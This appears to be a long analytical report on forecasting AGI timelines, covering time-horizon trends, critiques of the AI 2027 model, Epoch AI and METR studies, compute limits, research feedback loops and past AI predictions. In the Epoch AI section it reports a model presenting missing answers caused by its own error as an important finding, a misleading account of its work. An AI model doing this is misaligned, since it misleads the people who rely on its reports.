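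4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After *t* months, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The difference from an ordinary exponential is small at first and then enormous:

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
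| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

These figures leave out a further speedup that the model added for AI's help with research.

The 45 months don't depend on where the curve starts. titotal pointed out that AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would still pass a trillion-year target before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the model's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

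The choice of target also makes little difference on the faster curve. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. AI would reach these targets 28 months apart if the doubling time stayed constant, but less than eight months apart on the faster curve.

titotal also fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research by well over half since 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. The authors' preferred model had a separate problem. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen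 themselves.

The AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500. The backward run had exposed a bug, and fixing it made the project's median nine months later. All the changes, including corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

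They kept the faster curve and said they should have given it more weight. Lifland's main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend must grow faster than exponentially at some point if such an AI ever arrives. He also argues that long tasks require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

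titotal doubts this, because AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short tasks. An amateur with good tutorials might get through a week's job, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience.

The authors answer that a forecaster who assumes a much lower starting horizon, such as a nanosecond, should also assume a longer first doubling. They think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so the whole curve should move later.

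Lifland's argument about infinity is sound if AI eventually surpasses people on tasks of every length, but it doesn't show when the trend will speed up. He grants that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI reaches that point. He guessed that the speedup would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, where METR had no data in 2025.

The two curves will soon be easier to tell apart. For April 2026, they give 80% horizons of about 2 and 3.5 hours, and models reached three hours that month, which is consistent with either curve. For early 2027, they give about 10 and 38 hours. A result nearer 38 would favour faster growth, though it couldn't show that the horizon would become infinite.

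### From test problems to open theorems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that benchmark progress can carry over to something more important. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier.

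All these problems had known answers. Todd had thought the gap between solving them and having new insights might be larger, but in mathematics it closed within months. Todd writes that in September AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

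In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the same products of entries, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that calculating the permanent with only additions, subtractions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A proof found with AI appeared the same month for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

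These results show that such systems can do more than repeat what people have already worked out, since nobody had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for a model to copy. Many human proofs only combine known techniques, and a sceptic might say the same of these. But if combining known techniques can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it may also supply some of the ideas that AGI needs.

It is still plausible that AI lacks judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. People chose these problems and stated them exactly, and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify. An AI can try thousands of approaches if something reliably rejects the bad ones, but it has no such check when deciding which question a research team should study next year. The mathematical results are therefore much stronger evidence that AI can have new ideas than that it has this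 judgement.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tested that kind of judgement on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks in February 2026. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

In October, Epoch AI ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the work against the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

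In November Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The leading models' average scores were:

| Model | Month | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

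Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index but 17 points apart here, so the index must leave out something that matters in this work.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

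An average of 65% or 82% doesn't mean that AI is that far along the way to automation. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements first. An employee would still have to find and fix the remaining mistakes, which can take a long time if the report looks finished.

However, "none on any task" somewhat understates what AI could do. Epoch AI had removed one simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the company now partly automates it. If evaluators remove each task once AI masters it, the models will always fail the tasks that remain. Two Claude models also matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, though they fell short of Epoch AI's own staff.

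Other tests of whole jobs suggest that AI is improving but unreliable. In 2025 Scale AI reported that the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported results from simulated nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The two tests differ too much for their results to form a trend.

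AI companies' revenue is a rougher check. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that this revenue is quite directly related to what the companies' models can do in the real world, and that it was growing faster than *AI 2027* had predicted. The blog's author agreed that the revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it was still low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied, perhaps because customers run into weaknesses that the benchmarks miss.

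### METR's trials with software developers

METR has also measured whether AI helps people do their own work faster. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

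The best models at the time had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so a model could do many hour-long test tasks on its own and still slow down an expert working on a familiar project. The trial also showed that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

But METR measured that slowdown in early 2025, and its later data suggest a speedup. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that the follow-up, published in February 2026, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

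METR (2026) considers those estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the developer's total time, but if the developer kept those five tasks out of the trial, the trial would show no saving.

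METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it couldn't measure time properly when a developer ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial could no longer measure how much.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Some results would show fairly clearly that progress on measured tasks carries over to open-ended work:

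- METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed, and models judge philosophical arguments as well as people do.
- Epoch AI fixes a list of tasks in advance, keeps the ones AI masters, and finds that a model meets the employee standard on most of them. Other employers, in fields such as law or engineering, find the same.
- A new trial finds that AI saves a lot of time on finished work. To avoid the problem with withheld tasks, the researchers could assign whole teams at random and count everything each team completes over several months.
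- Time horizons on AI companies' own work begin to catch up with those on METR's tasks. Naam found that the gap was growing.
- Models that do well on old benchmarks do equally well on new, private ones with no time to train for them.

If AI improved on all of these at about the pace of METR's trend, that would be strong evidence that the trend measures progress towards AGI. If time horizons on checkable tasks instead passed a month in 2027 and a year in 2028 while AI's evaluations were still useless to METR, the sceptics would have good reason to say that the trend measured something else.

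## Whether the pace of research can itself be forecast

Even someone who knew exactly how much progress AGI still required couldn't predict when it would arrive without knowing how fast research would proceed. Simple trend forecasts assume that the pace stays roughly constant, but there are reasons to expect it to change. AI companies may run short of money, electricity, chips or data, which would slow their research, though AI is also doing more of that research, which speeds it up.

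### Money, electricity, chips and data

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. In October, Fortune reported plans for 2026 that add up to as much as $740 billion. If spending kept growing by about 80% a year, they would spend nearly $8 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of the world economy. That seems unlikely unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

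Revenue is growing quickly too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Companies also borrow heavily to build data centres before the revenue arrives. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that existing debt, leases, guarantees and promised purchases bring the biggest cloud companies' total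 exposure to just over $4 trillion.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If demand for the AI company's products then falls short, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a buyer. The Bank warns that such links make stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It doesn't say when a shock will come, which is a problem for anyone extending a trend in compute. Investors can change their minds within a week, so a funding shock could come with much less warning than a shortage of power stations, which would be visible years ahead.

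Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how large a training run the other inputs would allow by 2030. The last column below shows when the largest run would reach each limit if training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023:

| Input | Largest run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 | Date at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10,000 times | late 2029 |
| Chips | 50,000 times | early 2031 |
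| Data | 80,000 times | spring 2031 |

Electricity is the first constraint, because a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips available for AI in 2030 was 20 times its low one. But if training compute grows fourfold a year, a 20-fold error changes the date when the limit is reached by only about two years.

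The data estimate includes images and video, and human-written text could run out sooner. In a separate 2024 study, Epoch AI put the usable public stock of such text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. By 2025, Alibaba had already trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Developers can add artificial text or train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a shortage would probably do the most harm in fields where good examples are rare and hard to check.

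Reaching one of these limits wouldn't stop progress. If compute growth fell from fourfold a year to twofold, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, or 72% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing, the pace would fall to 44%, and algorithms would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast to make up the loss. The question is then whether AI can speed up research by that much.

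### When the feedback accelerates and when it fades

Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models of this loop, many years of progress take only months.

The loop has to overcome two obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has a limited effect. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Dividing by the difficulty of the next improvement, *D*, gives a simple growth equation:

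pace of software progress = k × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 ÷ D

Labour includes the work that AI does, compute means the chips that run experiments, and *k* is a constant.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour doubles, and 2^0.55 is about 1.46, so research gets 46% more done. Progress accelerates if the next doubling of efficiency is less than 46% harder than the last one, and fades if it is more than 46% harder. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

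| How much harder each doubling is | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12, 10, 8, 7 |
| 46% | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 100% | 12, 16, 22, 31 |

Buying more chips for experiments makes acceleration easier. If research compute also doubled with each doubling of efficiency, progress would accelerate as long as difficulty rose by less than 100%.

Nobody has measured the rise in difficulty well enough to say which row applies. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a ratio that must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Their range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Erdil's 10–20% chance of a powerful software loop within three years and Kokotajlo's much higher one are both consistent with that range.

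The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole job at most ten times as fast.

Under the same equation, a modest rise in the overall pace requires a large rise in research labour. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the Los Alamos physicists wouldn't have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast, because they also had to wait for factories to produce uranium and plutonium. With research compute fixed, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growth in training compute accounts for the other half, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast, which takes more than seven times as much labour.

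### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed outside study so far of whether such an acceleration has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

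METR's headline estimate of a doubled pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

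When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower figure may be safer for forecasting the whole industry, though whichever company was ahead would reach AGI first.

Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the pace. Including unreleased internal models filled in the trend line and made that explanation much harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records of these models and from interviews, and didn't ask to try the models themselves.

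METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

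Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't see the analysis behind that finding. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

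Bot Mutiny adds that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

The size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI the plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's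 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The 80% figure matters more for forecasting than the 1.9. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should increase it, but if the cause was a one-off improvement in training, the pace may soon return to normal.

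Surveys of staff are weak evidence on this point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its survey for a small sample, coarse questions and leading framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". An earlier METR trial with software developers found that people can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

Researchers' productivity can be estimated from how much code they produce instead of from their own reports. Thomas Kwa of METR used the growth in Anthropic's code output to argue that its researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues dispute this. He estimated a factor of 2.33 to 2.66 after allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code. METR (2026), which published the analysis in July, lists reasons why the real figure could be lower. AI may write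 twice as much code as a person for the same function, and researchers may now produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

By Greenblatt's equation, making labour 2.33 to 2.66 times as productive would speed up software progress by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace would rise by about a third. Kwa's estimate is therefore too low to explain a doubling of the overall pace by itself. Productivity may have risen further between July and October, the equation may be wrong, or something else may have contributed.

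Tadepalli argues that added research compute contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. If labour and research compute both double, the pace of software progress also doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration when the added research compute is counted separately. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because the chips used to test ideas are separate from those used to train the final model. If he is right, the acceleration depends partly on continued spending, and a funding crisis could end much of it.

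Epoch AI gives a different explanation for a broader speed-up. Three of the four capability measures it examined had accelerated, apparently because companies had learned to train models to reason. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes more than a year of such models. The introduction of reasoning models therefore can't easily explain why progress at Anthropic sped up again after October 2025, although later improvements in reasoning training might.

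### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Model, the group's main forecasting model, simulates the feedback loop. It starts with forecasts of compute, estimates how much of the coding and experiment selection AI can take over at each level of ability, and calculates how much faster software then improves. The group runs it many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

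In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive. Their medians, assuming that companies went as fast as they could, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date after October 2070.

They also published a simpler calculation based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2x and expected an Automated Coder to need 20x. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the model projects only the part above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, and at five months each, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

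Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4x in April, and the group's corrected estimate from their surveys gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Using those two figures instead, and treating the uplift as still 4x in August, gives a date around the end of May 2027. Starting from 1.2x and keeping the five-month doubling time gives May 2029, so the forecast shifts by two years depending on which estimates one uses.

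METR's assessment came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly what one gets by attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. They then used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
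| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

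The research taste method gives two dates, the later of which allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. The benchmark method gives July if AI had contributed almost nothing a year earlier, and December if staff reports of the speed-up are accurate.

The group gets the February date by discarding most of the model's runs. If it also requires the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moves later, because the remaining runs accelerate more slowly. This second condition matters a good deal because it takes two measurements to tell whether the speed is rising.

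The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears. Several use Anthropic's own figures, and METR's report influenced the group more than anything else. Davidson's model also assumes that the disputed loop exists. The straight-line method is more informative because it reaches SAR in 2027 without assuming that automation will speed up research any further. It still depends on research taste being measurable and continuing to improve until AI surpasses the best human researchers.

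After weighing these results, all the authors forecast that SAR was likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people had started treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

### What the missed forecast shows

The AI Futures Project had not expected the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

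Sceptics can take this as evidence that nobody can predict the pace of AI research. Specialists who had modelled the feedback loop in detail were badly wrong about a date less than three months away. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusions. If they don't know why the model failed, they have little reason to trust the date of February 2027 that the same model gives once they discard most of its runs.

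Forecasters who expect AGI early answer that the model underestimated the pace of progress, so its dates should be moved earlier rather than discarded.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose that in August a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that the feedback loop was strong and a 90% chance that it was weak. Suppose also that the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was 30% with a strong loop and 1% with a weak one. The overall chance of the speed-up was then 3.9%, just under the figure from Kokotajlo's model. If the speed-up happened, the forecaster should raise the probability of a strong loop from 10% to 77%.

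But if there was also a 10% chance that the investigators would report such a speed-up when the true one was smaller, the probability of the strong loop should rise only to 27%. A surprising measurement is partly a reason to doubt its accuracy, and the public can't examine most of the evidence for this one.

The forecast also missed partly because the group misjudged how fast research was already moving. METR measured the pace since October 2025, so much of the acceleration had already happened when the group made its August forecast. Anthropic had the relevant data. Its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Better access to companies' data would have reduced this kind of error, so it doesn't imply that future discoveries are unpredictable. But it does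 mean that outsiders may be forecasting from a starting point that is months out of date.

When a model predicts slower progress than actually occurs, and the reasons are unknown, it seems reasonable to move the median earlier and also widen the range on both sides. The model may be missing something that slows progress as well as something that speeds it up.

### From pace to date

Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the pace Anthropic kept up between March 2024 and October 2025. It would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at 2 times and 8 months at 3 times, so the date varies by less than a year across METR's whole range of uncertainty.

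If a 2x pace itself doubles every year, the milestone arrives after about 9 months. For *M* months of remaining progress at the earlier pace and a present pace of *p*, the formula is

time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + M × ln 2 ÷ (12 × p))

With M = 24 and p = 2, the expression in brackets is 1.69 and the answer is 9.1 months. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

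But the remaining distance is unknown too. It could be one year of earlier progress or ten. The table gives the time needed in months, and its last column lets the extra speed fade, so that a 2x pace falls to 1.5x after a year and 1.25x after two:

| Remaining distance at the earlier pace | 1.3x | 2x | 3x | 2x, doubling every year | 2x, fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
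| 2 years | 18 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 years | 46 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 44 |
| 10 years | 92 | 60 | 40 | 26 | 103 |

The times range from 8 to 18 months if two years of progress remain, and from 4 months to more than eight and a half years if the amount of progress remaining is unknown. Whether the feedback accelerates or fades changes the time by only five months if two years of progress remain, but by more than six years if ten remain.

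The probability distribution widens in the same way. If the four distances are equally likely, and so are the three constant paces, the median is about 19 months. The milestone has a 42% chance of arriving within a year and a 33% chance of taking more than three years. Someone certain that two years of progress remained would have put the chance of more than three years at zero.

Dividing a timeline by the pace of research also assumes that faster research shortens every stage. If AGI needs two years of research at the earlier pace and then three years of data from medical trials, doubling the pace of research cuts the total from five years to four, rather than to the two and a half that dividing the whole timeline by two would give.

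## What past AI forecasts got right and wrong

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics tend to cite the early predictions, which were far too optimistic, and forecasters who expect AGI soon tend to cite those from the last two years, most of which were too cautious.

### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Both took about forty years. A program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would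 largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI research was heading for trouble, and he was mostly right. But he had also mocked how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called MacHack. His long-range view was better than Simon's, but it didn't help him judge what programs would do two years later.

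Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. People rarely quote the 1972 poll in which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed 67 computer scientists. Most of them were right not to expect human-level AI within the next forty years.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, started from a much larger set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

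The predicted dates varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years were common, but many predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. That distance is convenient because it is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check during the predictor's career. Another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

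Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat the same kind of task and quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI get no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that managers can often schedule "grind" but not insight, and gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. Hardly anyone forecast when that proof would come, and it came 14 years later with the help of AI.

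*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that paper's best-known finding, that expert predictions looked just like everyone else's, to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently taken a column showing how each person reached a prediction to show whether that person was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, because they had cited a model or argument on some occasions but not others.

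Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though the data are sparse. The table can't show who was right, and AGI researchers may be more optimistic only because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The correction doesn't change the wide spread of dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that when predictions differ by a century, many must be badly wrong, but the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

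Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions, most of them from before the 1990s, had placed AI about as far in the future as the other predictions did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because until AGI exists, a predicted date can be proved wrong only by being too early. If six forecasts made in 2000 gave the dates 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and AGI arrives in 2036, then only the first two will have failed by 2026, both because they were too early. In 2036 it will be clear that three were too early and three were too late. A list of failed AGI dates would therefore look over-optimistic even if forecasters had no bias.

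### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem by putting the same question to many people, including those who wouldn't have volunteered a date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the older, less demanding definition of HLMI.

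Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led a larger series for the research group AI Impacts. It uses the stricter definition of HLMI, unaided machines that outperform people at every task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the 2023 results with those of the year before. The dates below are those at which the combined answers reach 50%:

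| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Almost all the questions were the same in each wave, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain the jump. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably explains much of it. Still, the 2022 median was a poor guide to what the same profession would think a year later.

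The two columns for 2023 are 69 years apart. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations. The occupations question was only about when machines could do every job better and more cheaply, not when employers would use them. Since jobs are made of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, apart from any difference in cost. Different respondents answered the two questions, so individuals weren't contradicting themselves. Perhaps people asked about occupations pictured a surgeon or a plumber, while people asked about tasks pictured something closer to a benchmark.

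Forecasts also depend on how the survey asks for a probability. Respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within a stated number of years tended to imply later dates than those asked for the year by which they expected a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this framing effect is about as large as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023.

Analysts of AI timeline surveys have to turn a few numbers from each respondent into a probability curve, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement. If three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%, the median is 50% but the mean is 45%. A survey that uses the mean will therefore report a later date for a 50% chance than one that uses the median.

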